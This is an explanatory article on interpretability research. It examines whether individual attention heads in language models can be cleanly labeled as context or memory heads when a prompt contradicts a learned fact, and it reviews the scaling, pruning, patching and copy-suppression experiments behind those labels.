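# Whether individual attention heads can be cleanly labeled as context or memory components

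## What an attention head does and what the labels claim

A large language model can take an answer from the prompt or from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which store many facts. When the two disagree, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) gives a standard example, in which a prompt asserts that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The answer from the weights, "Warsaw", is called parametric, and the answer from the prompt, "London", is called contextual.

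Several groups have traced how models settle such conflicts to attention heads, small units of which a model has hundreds or thousands. In their account, some heads promote the contextual answer (context heads) and others promote the parametric answer (memory heads), so scaling or deleting a few of them changes which answer the model gives. Such interventions could help someone who wants a model to follow fresh documents, or someone who wants it to ignore misleading text planted in a prompt. Whether they can do either depends largely on what the labels mean, and understanding the labels takes some knowledge of how a head works.

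### How a head reads and writes

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. The vector starts as a learned embedding of the token. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and the output of an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

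Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum once the rescaling factor is fixed. The logit for London, for example, includes a separate contribution from each attention head and each MLP. Without this property, it would make little sense to ask which answer a single head promotes.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out what one head contributes. They showed that a layer's heads act independently and that their outputs simply add. The output of a head at position i is

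hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j (up to a normalization), and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share of position i's reading that goes to position j. The shares are positive and sum to one. The learned query and key matrices produce them by comparing the stream at i with the stream at j. These matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The value matrix V and the output matrix O form the OV circuit, which turns what the head reads into what it writes. The two circuits are separable. One could run the model once to record the attention weights, then run it again with those weights held fixed and study the writing alone.

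At the last position of the Poland prompt, where the model is about to answer, a head might attend to "London" and have an OV circuit that copies, meaning that it raises the logit of whatever token the head reads. Such a head looks like the purest kind of context head. Copying is common. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads did it to a significant degree.

A different head might read "Poland" and write "Warsaw". Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, looked for such heads by examining the weights. They multiplied a head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other, which gives a table with a score for every pair of input and output tokens. They then checked how often a capital ranked near the top of its country's row. Zeroing the heads that did best on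 this check reduced accuracy on country-to-capital questions from 0.97 to 0.00, while zeroing random heads left it at 0.95. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that a single head's weights held the link from subject to attribute in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted a fact in GPT-2, and in 39.3% of those in GPT-J. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes some heads of this kind that write an attribute regardless of the question, such as "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from.

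Both kinds of head therefore read the prompt and rely on learned weights. They differ in which token they attend to and what their OV circuit does with it. The labels are not mutually exclusive by construction, because the formula above allows one head to copy from the prompt and recall a fact at the same time. For example, a head could split its attention between "London" and "Poland", copying the city and mapping the country to its capital.

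### Two kinds of conflict

The Poland prompt is a substitution conflict, in which a question follows a false sentence that puts London in Warsaw's place. Yu and colleagues built 62,992 such prompts by pairing countries with other countries' capitals, then checked which city the model named in its generated sentence. At least 80% of the time, it was either the true capital or the one in the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used nearly the same format but kept only countries whose capital the model got right without the false sentence. This matters because a model that never learned that Warsaw is Poland's capital has no parametric answer to conflict with London.

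*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) added a harder kind of conflict, the coherent conflict, which opens with the same false sentence and continues in fluent prose. Filled in for Poland, the template would describe London as the heart of the country and its centre of politics, arts and commerce, naming London three times before the question. For Gemma-2b, a small Google model, accuracy on capitals was 94.1% with no conflict, 15.1% under the substitution conflict and 1.1% under the coherent one.

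Both kinds of prompt have the same question and the same two candidate answers. But a head at the last position receives a rather different input, because there are more copies of "London" to attend to and earlier layers have written different information to the residual stream. If a label describes the head itself, it should apply in both cases.

### How researchers measure a head's contribution

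The most direct measurement is direct logit attribution, which multiplies the head's output at the last position by the unembedding vectors for "London" and "Warsaw". Yu and colleagues, who call it head attribution, subtracted one result from the other to get a single score per head.

Direct logit attribution leaves out everything that later layers do with what the head wrote. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, put the distinction in the language of causal analysis. Write Y for the logit, z for the head's normal output and z′ for a replacement:

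- Total effect = Y(head set to z′, later components recompute) − Y(head at z)
- Direct effect = Y(head set to z′, all other components held at their normal values) − Y(head at z)

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) presents a diagram with three nodes, in which A acts on B both directly and through C. The direct effect is the arrow from A to B alone, and the total effect also includes the path through C. Either effect can be larger than the other. A head may add nothing directly to London's logit and still be essential, because a later head uses its output to locate the word "London". Or a head may add 2.0 to the logit directly, but removing it may lower the logit by only 0.8 if later components make up the rest (self-repair).

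Ablation measures a head's total effect by replacing its output and comparing the model's logits before and after. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model far from its usual activations, whereas the other two replacements delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. If those prompts all ask for capitals, for example, these two replacements remove only the part of the head's output specific to Poland and London and keep whatever it contributes to "the answer is a city". Two teams could therefore correctly report different effects for the same head because they used different replacements.

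Ablation results need a baseline, because any large enough disturbance will change a model's output somewhat. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper about a vision model, therefore examines how much of an ablation's effect would follow from any perturbation of the same size at the same place. The random heads that Elhelo and Geva zeroed are a similar but less strict baseline, since a random head may write a much smaller vector than the head being tested.

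Ablation tests whether a head is necessary. The reverse experiment copies a head's output from one prompt into another to test whether it is sufficient to produce an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against treating the two tests as symmetric. If two heads both copy "London" and either one is enough, removing one changes little and makes that head appear unimportant, but inserting either head's output into a prompt that lacks London produces the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified single-block model, showing that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

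Ablating heads one by one is slow, and a gradient gives an estimate for all of them together. The importance score that Jin and colleagues first used is

I = E | H · ∂L/∂H |

where H is the head's output and L is the loss on a chosen answer. The product inside the bars is the rate at which the loss changes as one scales the head up from its normal size. They computed the score with "Warsaw" as the target and again with "London", and took the difference. Their own objection to the method is that the gradient mixes in the influence of other heads. The absolute value causes trouble as well, because a head that strongly suppresses an answer can score as high as one that promotes it.

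For this reason, they turned to path patching. The researchers first run the model on the original prompt and record every head's output. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, with "London" replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. In a third run, they use the original prompt again and hold every head at its recorded output, except the head under study, which gets its output from the corrupted run. The score is the resulting change in the gap between the two answers' probabilities. Later heads can't respond to the change, so the head's own contribution is easier to see. The researchers describe freezing the heads but don't mention the MLPs. If the MLPs recompute, the score includes their response as well as the head's direct effect.

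Scaling a head's output is a way to measure its effect and the usual way to control it. The output is multiplied by a factor α, where 1 changes nothing, 0 is equivalent to zero ablation, and a negative value reverses what the head writes. Multiplying the value vectors by α has the same effect because the OV circuit is linear. Changing the attention weights is more selective than scaling the output, which affects what the head takes from every token. For example, setting the weight on "London" to zero removes what the head took from "London" but keeps what it took from "Poland".

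### What a difference conceals

An invented head shows why this matters for labels. On the Poland prompt it puts 0.8 of its attention on "London" and 0.2 on "Poland". Its OV circuit copies cities and maps countries to capitals, each with a strength of 2.5 logits at full attention. It therefore adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to London's logit and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 to Warsaw's. The difference is 1.5 in London's favour, and a study that scores heads by the difference will call it a context head. Two other invented heads would get the same score:

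| Head | Adds to London | Adds to Warsaw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves both answers | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Serves London only | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Suppresses both, Warsaw more | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |

Only the head in the middle row fits the ordinary meaning of "context head".

The lost 0.5 can decide the output. If the first head is in place, the logits might be 12.0 for "London", 11.5 for "Warsaw" and 11.2 for "the", a word to which the head adds nothing. Someone who wants the parametric answer, "Warsaw", deletes this "context head". London falls to 10.0 and Warsaw to 11.0. Judged by the logit difference, the deletion succeeded, since Warsaw now leads London by a full point. But the model's top choice is now "the", because the deletion also took 0.5 from Warsaw.

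The logit difference is still useful. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to other metrics, partly because it ignores components that raise every candidate equally, such as those that only indicate that a name comes next. Probabilities have a worse fault, because the same 2-logit change can shift an answer's probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on where it started. Yet they also recommend checking the individual logits, since a patch that damages the model can look like progress on the difference. The difference is the right tool for studying what separates London from Warsaw, but a poor one for testing whether a head supports only one of them. The individual logits also need some care, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the output. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average over the vocabulary first, so "adds 0.5 to Warsaw" means that the head adds 0.5 more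 to Warsaw than to an average token.

The same head's label can also change without any change in its weights. If a longer passage shifted the head's attention to 0.2 on "London" and 0.8 on "Poland", the head would add 0.5 to London and 2.0 to Warsaw, so it would be labeled a memory head.

### Three conditions for a clean label

To call a head a context head or a memory head without qualification is to claim three separate things.

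Exclusivity means that a head serves only one source. Jin and colleagues come close to asserting this when they write that the heads may act in a "mutually exclusive capacity" during conflicts. Yu and colleagues are more guarded, noting in a footnote that their memory head may have jobs other than promoting memorized answers. But a head can do several jobs and still serve one source. For example, a head that maps countries to both capitals and languages draws on memory for both. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks heads down into their main directions of reading and writing. One head in Llama 3.2-1B linked words about holidays and also contained directions related to locating positions. The paper rightly criticizes giving each head a single name, but a head like this could still be exclusive. Testing exclusivity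 requires looking at the contextual and memorized answers separately.

The second condition, stability, is that the head keeps its role across prompts. A head's weights are fixed after training, but its attention and the residual stream it reads from both depend on the prompt. Elhelo and Geva compared the outputs predicted from the weights of heads in Llama-3.1 8B with what the heads actually wrote. For mapping a country to its capital, the correlation was 0.85 whether or not the surrounding text could influence the head. For mapping a word to its last letter, it dropped from 0.67 to 0.36 when the text could influence the head. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts that produced them, so a label based on substitution conflicts about capitals strictly applies only to those conflicts. Jin and colleagues make a much broader claim when they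 call their heads "universal".

The last condition is that removing the head removes the function, with no other component compensating. This matters more for controlling the model than for describing it. A head might copy "London" on every prompt and do nothing else, so its label would be accurate for the intact model, yet deleting it might change little because other components take over. Comparing the head's direct effect with its total effect reveals such cases.

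These conditions are demanding, and a looser label, such as "promotes the contextual answer on average in prompts like these", could be true and useful where the strict one fails. Problems arise when someone tests only the looser label and then intervenes as if the strict one held.

Labels are also hard to compare between models, because heads have no common numbering. Yu and colleagues found their memory head at layer 15, head 7 in Pythia-1.4b, at layer 17, head 17 in Pythia-2.8b, and at layer 35, head 19 in GPT-2 XL. Even within a layer the order is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their weights leaves their summed output unchanged. We can therefore ask whether another model has heads of this kind, but not whether "the same head" keeps its label there. The answer depends on a study's criterion for labeling heads. Jin and colleagues took the top 5% of heads by score, which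 gives 60 memory heads and 60 context heads in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Every model has a top 5%, so a ranking will always find such heads, even if none of them has a meaningful role. Elhelo and Geva instead required a head to map at least 15% of a relation's word pairs correctly, a threshold they set after a comparison with randomly initialized heads and one that no head in a given model might meet.

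## The experiments that named context heads and memory heads

The labels come from two studies of world capitals. In 2023 Yu and colleagues found individual heads that, when scaled, changed which city a model named, and called them memory heads and in-context heads. A year later Jin and colleagues extended the idea to groups of heads, which they called memory heads and context heads. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, then copied the outputs of such heads into unrelated prompts and got the model to answer questions that those prompts did not contain. Together, these results are strong evidence that the labels describe something real.

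### Scaling a single head

Yu and colleagues began by counting how often countries and cities appear in the Pile, the 210 million documents that the Pythia models learned from. Models named the true capital more often when the country or the false city was common in those documents. Larger models relied more on memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated this behavioural work on 31 models, but did not repeat the interventions on heads. Larger models again gave more memorized answers, and the effect of country frequency appeared in 17 of the models, though not in Qwen3-32B, the largest.

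To find a mechanism, Yu and colleagues sampled 100 prompts on which Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, gave the contextual answer and 100 on which it gave the parametric one. They ran these in batches of five and computed each head's logit difference between the two cities. Many heads changed role from batch to batch, but some consistently favored the same type of answer. The memory heads had the stronger effects. In a sample of 20 prompts, the largest push towards the parametric answer was 10 logits, compared with 4 towards the contextual answer.

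The researchers used attribution only to shortlist heads. They then scaled each candidate by a range of factors on the same 200 prompts and kept the head whose scaling flipped the most answers. For memory, this was head 15.7 (layer 15, head 7), with a factor of −0.7.

On the full set of prompts, that change raised the share of contextual answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut parametric answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed the frequency effect, so the model repeated the false city about as often for famous countries as for obscure ones. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because a damaged model tends to give fewer usable answers, and this one named one of the two cities about 90% of the time, up from 69%.

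The contextual share rose 60 points while the parametric share fell only 39. This complicates the result, because about a third of the gain came, on balance, from answers that had named neither city. Most of those answers had just repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". After the scaling, the model started to copy the prompt's whole sentence. The number of outputs that began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of these gave the contextual answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the head down makes the model attend more to the prompt, but they did not test this.

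When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the usual question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", without changing any attention heads, Qwen3-14B's share of parametric answers rose from 0% to 95%. Some of head 15.7's effect could therefore come from the new form of the answer, though neither study measured how much.

A negative factor reverses a head's effect rather than removing it. Suppose a head favours Warsaw by 10 logits. Deleting the head removes those 10 logits, while a factor of −0.7 makes it favour London by 7. The headline result comes from a negative factor, so it does not show what the model would do without the head.

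The other interventions on Pythia-1.4b had weaker effects. Scaling the memory head up raised parametric answers only from 43% to 50%. Scaling the context head up tenfold raised the contextual share by about 12 points and lowered the parametric share by about 20. It helped little when the false city was a common one. The evidence for a context head in this model is therefore much weaker than the evidence for a memory head. It is also unclear which head the paper means, since it numbers the context head 19.14 in the interventions, 19.12 in a table and 19.4 in an analysis of its weights.

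An analysis by Yu and colleagues gives some support, independent of prompts, for calling head 15.7 a memory head. They used singular value decomposition to break the head's OV matrix into the directions in which it writes, then looked up the tokens that each direction promotes most. Many of the lists were geographical. One had "Italian", "Italy" and "Naples", and another had "Greece" and "Athens". The lists for head 19.4 had no visible theme. The researchers concluded that the memory head holds geographical knowledge rather than a general sense of what is true.

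The head's failure on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about many subjects, fits this reading. Scaling the head by the same factor lowered the shares of both answers there, and the model gave more invalid answers. Yu and colleagues did not retune for this test, so a new search might have found a better head. In a different sample of capital prompts, they found a second memory head, 11.11. Scaling it had similar effects, but its weights had no readable theme.

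This study assumed exclusivity, one of the three conditions for a clean label, by giving each head a single signed number, so no head could belong to both groups. The researchers tested stability, and the memory head failed outside geography. They tested removal only in part, because the scaling factor they chose reversed the head's output instead of removing it. Scaling the head did change what the model wrote, so later components did not cancel the change. The discovery of head 11.11 suggests that no single head is responsible for the parametric answer.

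### Where the two answers enter

Jin and colleagues first asked where in the network the conflict arises. They knocked out parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 448 heads, and measured how the probability of each model's original answer changed. From the results, they proposed a three-stage account.

In the first stage, MLPs in the early layers enrich the vectors for the country and the city in the false sentence. Zeroing the MLP updates over five neighbouring layers did a lot of damage in the early layers of GPT-2 XL and almost none in the late layers. In the second stage, attention carries the question to the last position. Blocking attention from the last position to the relation in the question ("capital") did damage in the early to middle layers, and blocking its attention to the country in the question did damage in somewhat later layers.

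The answers compete in the third stage. When GPT-2 XL was about to answer from memory, cutting the last position's attention to the false city made the true capital more probable, while cutting its attention to the country in the false sentence made the true capital less probable. So the last position seems to copy "London" from its earlier mention and recall "Warsaw" from "Poland", both through attention in the middle and late layers.

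A second measurement, the extraction rate, is consistent with this. It is the share of prompts on which multiplying a component's output at the last position by the unembedding matrix gives the model's eventual answer as the top token. In GPT-2 XL, the rate was much higher for attention than for MLPs, and extraction occurred mainly in the second half of the 48 layers. Fouilhé and colleagues applied a similar projection to the whole residual stream after each layer, in newer models as well. A clear gap between the two answers appeared only in the second half of the network.

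A variant of the experiment raises a problem for the labels. Jin and colleagues put a true sentence before the false one, so that the prompt named both Warsaw and London. GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied the answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it from the country. A head that promotes "Warsaw" on such a prompt is acting as a context head, even though the model had also memorized that answer. Jin and colleagues did not report which heads did the copying or what the memory heads did.

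### Sorting heads into two groups

Jin and colleagues' gradient method gives each head a memory score, computed from prompts on which the model gave the parametric answer, and a context score, computed from prompts on which it gave the contextual answer. If both scores came from the same prompts, they would be exact opposites, because each is the difference between the same two quantities, taken in opposite order. No head could then rank high on both. With separate sets of prompts, a head can be in the top 5% of both rankings. The paper does not report how many heads were, although that count would be the most direct check on its suggestion that the heads are mutually exclusive.

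In a different check of the groups, the researchers computed extraction rates head by head for the 60 memory heads, the 60 context heads and a random 5% of heads, once for the true capital and once for the false one. Memory heads and context heads extracted different answers, and the researchers call the difference between the rates significant. They plot the rates by layer but don't state the numbers.

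This is the best evidence for exclusivity in their paper, because it treats the two answers separately and uses a different measurement from the one that formed the groups. But the extraction rate counts only each head's top token. A head that adds 2.0 to London's logit and 0.5 to Warsaw's would have "London" as its top token and look like a pure context head. The rates are also averages over a group, which could include some heads that promote both answers.

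### Choosing heads to prune

Their control method, PH3 (Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing), scores heads by path patching. The context score comes from hiding "London", as described earlier. For the memory score, Jin and colleagues explain in an appendix that they keep "London" and replace "Poland" with the placeholder in both the false sentence and the question. Each score measures how much a head's support for an answer depends on the token that leads to that answer. A head that reads both tokens could score high on both, so this method also allows overlap.

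To make a model follow the prompt, PH3 then prunes the heads with the lowest context scores by zeroing them. These are the heads whose response to "London" most suppressed London as the answer, and they need not be the heads with the highest memory scores. For example, a head that lowers the logit of any city already in the prompt (copy suppression) would get a low context score without recalling anything about Poland. Successful pruning therefore shows that some heads suppress the contextual answer, but not that they retrieve the parametric one.

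On prompts about capitals, pruning to favor memory raised the share of parametric answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning to favor context raised the share of contextual answers from 50.3% to 88.8%, averaged over eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers used 200 development prompts to choose what fraction of heads to prune, between 1% and 15%, and 5% usually worked well. Selecting heads by path patching worked better than selecting them by gradient. In GPT-2 XL, pruning to favor memory gave 97.9% parametric answers with path patching and 72.4% with the gradient.

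Heads selected only on capitals often worked on other relations too, and Jin and colleagues base their claim of "universal" heads on such transfers. In Llama 2 7B, pruning to favor memory raised the parametric share from 18.8% to 73.7% on official languages and from 30.9% to 90.5% on continents. Pruning to favor context raised the contextual share on official languages from 80.3% to 99.9%.

The transfer was uneven, though. In OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, pruning for context reduced the contextual share on continents from 80.8% to 44.1%. The parametric share also fell, to 1.6%, so more than half of the answers were neither. In Llama 2 13B, pruning for memory cut the contextual share on continents from 93.3% to 45.4%, but the parametric share only rose from 5.6% to 11.9%. In both cases, the pruned heads were doing more than opposing the answer the researchers wanted.

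Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have other functions, such as tracking dependencies across a text, and that pruning them may harm the model's original abilities, which they did not examine. In one realistic test, they gave three models 1,000 real search questions with five retrieved passages each. Pruning 3% of the heads raised recall by an average of 4.8 points, so the models could evidently still read the passages. (The average gain of 6.2 points that they report matches the results for pruning combined with an instruction.)

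This study went further than the first on all three conditions. It tested exclusivity, but only through the top token and for groups of heads. It tested stability by reusing the same pruned heads on new relations and longer passages, but didn't score the heads again there, so a head could have changed its role unnoticed. Removing whole groups usually changed the answer despite any compensation, but this doesn't establish that removing any one of the 60 heads would change it.

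### Ranking heads with and without a document

Kahardipraja and colleagues used broader questions and newer, instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). Their main dataset, NQ-Swap, has 4,746 search questions with passages in which another name or number replaces the true answer. For example, one passage has Carrie Underwood expanding the palace of Versailles. Their in-context heads and parametric heads correspond to context heads and memory heads.

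To rank the heads they used AttnLRP, a method that starts from the logit of an answer and passes credit for it backwards through the network, layer by layer. A component's share of the credit is its relevance, which is positive if the component raised the logit and negative if it lowered it. They kept only the positive part and summed it over all token positions. A head's score is

D = (average relevance to the false answer, with the passage) − (average relevance to the true answer, without the passage)

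The 100 heads with the highest scores were labeled context heads, and the 100 with the lowest were labeled memory heads. Each group contains about 10% of the heads in Llama and Mistral and 15% in Gemma.

The method ranks heads in a single list, so no head can be in both groups. It also can't distinguish a head that contributes strongly in both settings from one that contributes nothing in either, because both score about zero. Dropping negative relevance also hides heads that suppress an answer.

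Several tests nevertheless supported the grouping. In Llama, zeroing 20 heads from the relevant group reduced recall (roughly, the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the reply) by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and on whether the model had a passage. Zeroing random heads had little effect. The researchers chose the heads using only NQ-Swap, but recall also fell on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Removing 20 of their context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen by a simpler method based on attention weights.

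Removing memory heads hardly affected answers when a passage was available, as expected if the labels are clean. But removing context heads hurt the model even when there was no passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by showing that some context heads read the answer in the passage, while others read the question, which the model needs with or without a passage.

They then removed heads in cases where the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. The upper half of the table gives recall of the true answer after removing context heads, and the lower half gives recall of the passage's false answer after removing memory heads.

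| Heads removed | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Context heads (true answer)** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 | 9.5 | 24.1 | 35.1 | 16.9 |
| Mistral | 12.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 13.3 | 27.7 | 20.3 | 9.2 |
| **Memory heads (false answer)** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 76.4 |
| Mistral | 67.6 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 66.6 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Removing the first 20 heads helped in every row. If the context heads only imposed the passage's answer, removing them all should return each model to its recall without a passage, which was 51.6 for Llama, 46.3 for Mistral and 44.6 for Gemma. Mistral nearly reached that level, Llama peaked well below it and then declined, and Gemma ended lower than it started. Individual answers were also mixed. Without its context heads, Llama correctly credited Versailles to Louis XIV, but when a passage attributed "Knockin'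 on Heaven's Door" to Jacques Cousteau, it produced an empty sentence about who wrote the lyrics instead of naming Bob Dylan.

### Inducing a function in another prompt

The study's most distinctive experiments used function vectors, which here are the outputs of single heads. The researchers recorded a head's output on one prompt, multiplied it by a constant and inserted it into another prompt. They tested this method on short biographies of 4,255 notable people.

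They began with the 40 heads most relevant to reading the question. They added a question, such as "At which date was he born?", to one person's biography and recorded what these heads wrote at the last position. They then inserted those outputs at the end of another person's biography, which had no question after it. The model usually answered the missing question about the second person.

For memory heads, the researchers recorded the outputs of 50 heads on an unfinished statement about one person and inserted them into the model's processing of a question about someone else. In one example, the statement was "John Backus was born in" and the question was about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation. Llama produced "computer scientist", Backus's occupation.

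For the heads that read the answer in a passage, which they call retrieval heads, they edited the attention weights instead. (The name usually means heads that attend most to the context token the model is about to output.) They inserted a poem's title into the middle of a biography and forced the heads to attend to it, and the model output the title. The table gives recall for each experiment, with the result for random heads in brackets.

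| Model | Question-reading heads | Memory heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 94.8 (18.0) | 38.8 (6.7) | 93.5 (15.9) |
| Mistral | 88.5 (9.5) | 44.0 (13.0) | 97.0 (8.6) |
| Gemma 2 | 88.0 (7.5) | 34.8 (6.8) | 87.4 (3.9) |

This is stronger support than a ranking can give, because some heads will rank highest whatever they do. Ablation shows that the heads matter, but many ways of stopping a model from saying "Warsaw" have nothing to do with memory. Very few interventions would make a model call Helena Bonham Carter a computer scientist. The researchers could predict this error from the heads they had chosen, and random heads seldom produced such errors, even with a scaling factor tuned for them.

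It is less obvious what the memory heads carried, because the recorded statement was about where Backus was born, yet the answer gave his occupation. The heads may have written several facts about him at once, like those in *Summing Up the Facts* that write an attribute regardless of the question. Or they may have mostly written who he was, and later components looked up his occupation. In the second case, "memory head" would be a misleading name, because much of the recall would happen in other components.

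Kahardipraja and colleagues suspect that different memory heads specialize in different domains. When the statement and the question concerned the same attribute, 50 heads in Llama gave a recall of 69.4 for occupations but 13.3 for dates of birth. With 100 heads, recall for dates of birth rose to 37.4. Such specialization is consistent with the geographical head in Pythia and hard to reconcile with the idea of universal memory heads.

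The retrieval result is also limited because the researchers forced the heads' attention. They added 5 to the raw attention scores on the poem's title and then multiplied them by 1,000, which puts nearly all of a head's attention on one token. The result supports the claim that the heads' OV circuits copy what they read, but it doesn't show that their QK circuits would choose the right token in a real conflict. Better evidence for that comes from a simple classifier the researchers trained on how strongly the retrieval heads promoted a candidate answer. It separated answers that came from the passage from answers that came from memory with an area under the ROC curve of 94% to 98%, where 50% is chance. Such labels may be good enough to detect an answer's source even if they are too coarse to control it.

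The study contains evidence against its own division of heads into exclusive context and memory groups. Some of Gemma's question-reading heads had scores on the memory side. When the researchers used only question-reading heads that were also in the context group, Gemma's recall for the birth-date question fell from 99% to 22%. They also note that some heads in the middle of the ranking are not specialized for either source.

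The heads' roles were stable across the two question datasets but not across tasks. The heads that read questions did not induce translation, although a new search found 15 heads in Llama that did so almost as well as an explicit instruction. The attempt to induce translation in Gemma failed because the model's output was too unstable to score. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspect that Gemma, with only 672 heads, has to fit more functions into each one. Unlike the earlier two studies, theirs also tested removing each group of heads in the setting where that group should not matter, and only the memory heads passed.

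## Experiments on facts against copies, and their replications

When pruning heads makes a model follow its prompt, those heads may have been recalling a competing fact or only suppressing the copied answer. Researchers have been best able to distinguish these possibilities in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) raised this model's share of factual answers from about 4% to 50% by strengthening two heads. Two other teams then reproduced the result, changed the prompts and found little evidence that the heads recall facts.

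### Strengthening two heads

Each prompt states a falsehood and then starts to repeat it, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The researchers made 10,000 such prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads. They took the facts from CounterFact, the dataset on which Yu and colleagues' geographical memory head had failed. The true and false answers are each a single token, and a prediction counts as factual if it is the true answer, here "Apple".

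GPT-2 small preferred the false answer on 96% of the prompts. To find out why, Ortu and colleagues projected the outputs of layers and heads onto the two answers. The gap between the answers appeared after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to it than the MLPs did. The researchers then scored each head by direct logit attribution at the last position. The score, Δ, is what the head contributes to the false answer's logit minus what it contributes to the true answer's.

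Several heads, including L9H6 and L9H9 (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9), had large positive scores. L10H7 and L11H10 supplied 33% and 37% of all the negative contributions in the network, so by this measure they are GPT-2 small's memory heads. Ablating both heads cut factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, which seems to confirm this.

Ortu and colleagues strengthened the heads by multiplying one attention weight in each by 5, the weight from the last position to the false token. They changed it after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same and the total no longer came to one. Factual answers rose to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised them from 30% to 50%. The researchers tried four multipliers, and 5 worked best. Yu and colleagues had gained very little by scaling a memory head up, and Ortu and colleagues suggest that their own broader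 topics, different wording or narrower edit might explain the difference.

L10H7 and L11H10 attend mainly to the false token, "Google", just like the heads that copy it. It is therefore surprising that this edit works, since a head that recalls "Apple" ought to read "iPhone", and making it read "Google" more strongly ought to help "Google". The edit works because the two heads lower the false answer by 1.13 and 1.05 logits, more than any other head in the network, although they add less to the true answer than the average for their layers. If all of L10H7's −1.13 comes from reading the false token, multiplying the attention by 5 would turn it into about −5.7. "Apple" can then win without any extra support because the logit for "Google" has dropped.

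Ortu and colleagues recognized this and concluded that the heads favor the true answer by penalizing the false one, but they still described the factual mechanism as concentrated in these heads. Whether that description is fair depends on whether the heads suppress "Google" because it is false or only because it is a copy.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already studied L10H7 in detail, using ordinary web text of the kind GPT-2 learned from, with no planted falsehoods. It illustrates the head's main role with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict that the next word is "love", because it has just appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" in the text and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

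Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the OV circuit writes when the head reads each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also calculated where the QK circuit attends when the model is about to output a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended to that same token more than to any other.

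This second result could have been trivial, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that only matched similar vectors might pass the test too. To check this, the researchers repeated the calculation with a query that represented the token as an input instead of as a prediction, and the match was much weaker. So the head attends much more strongly to the word the model is about to output than to the word just read.

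Weights alone don't show how much of the head's behavior on real text this accounts for. To measure that, the researchers deleted everything the head did except copy suppression. They kept only its downward push on the tokens it read, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from normal, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions:

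share explained = 1 − (KL with only copy suppression left) / (KL with the head's direct output replaced by its average)

The result was 76.9%. It would have been 100% if copy suppression were the head's only function. The researchers don't explain the other 23%, or exactly when and how strongly the head acts.

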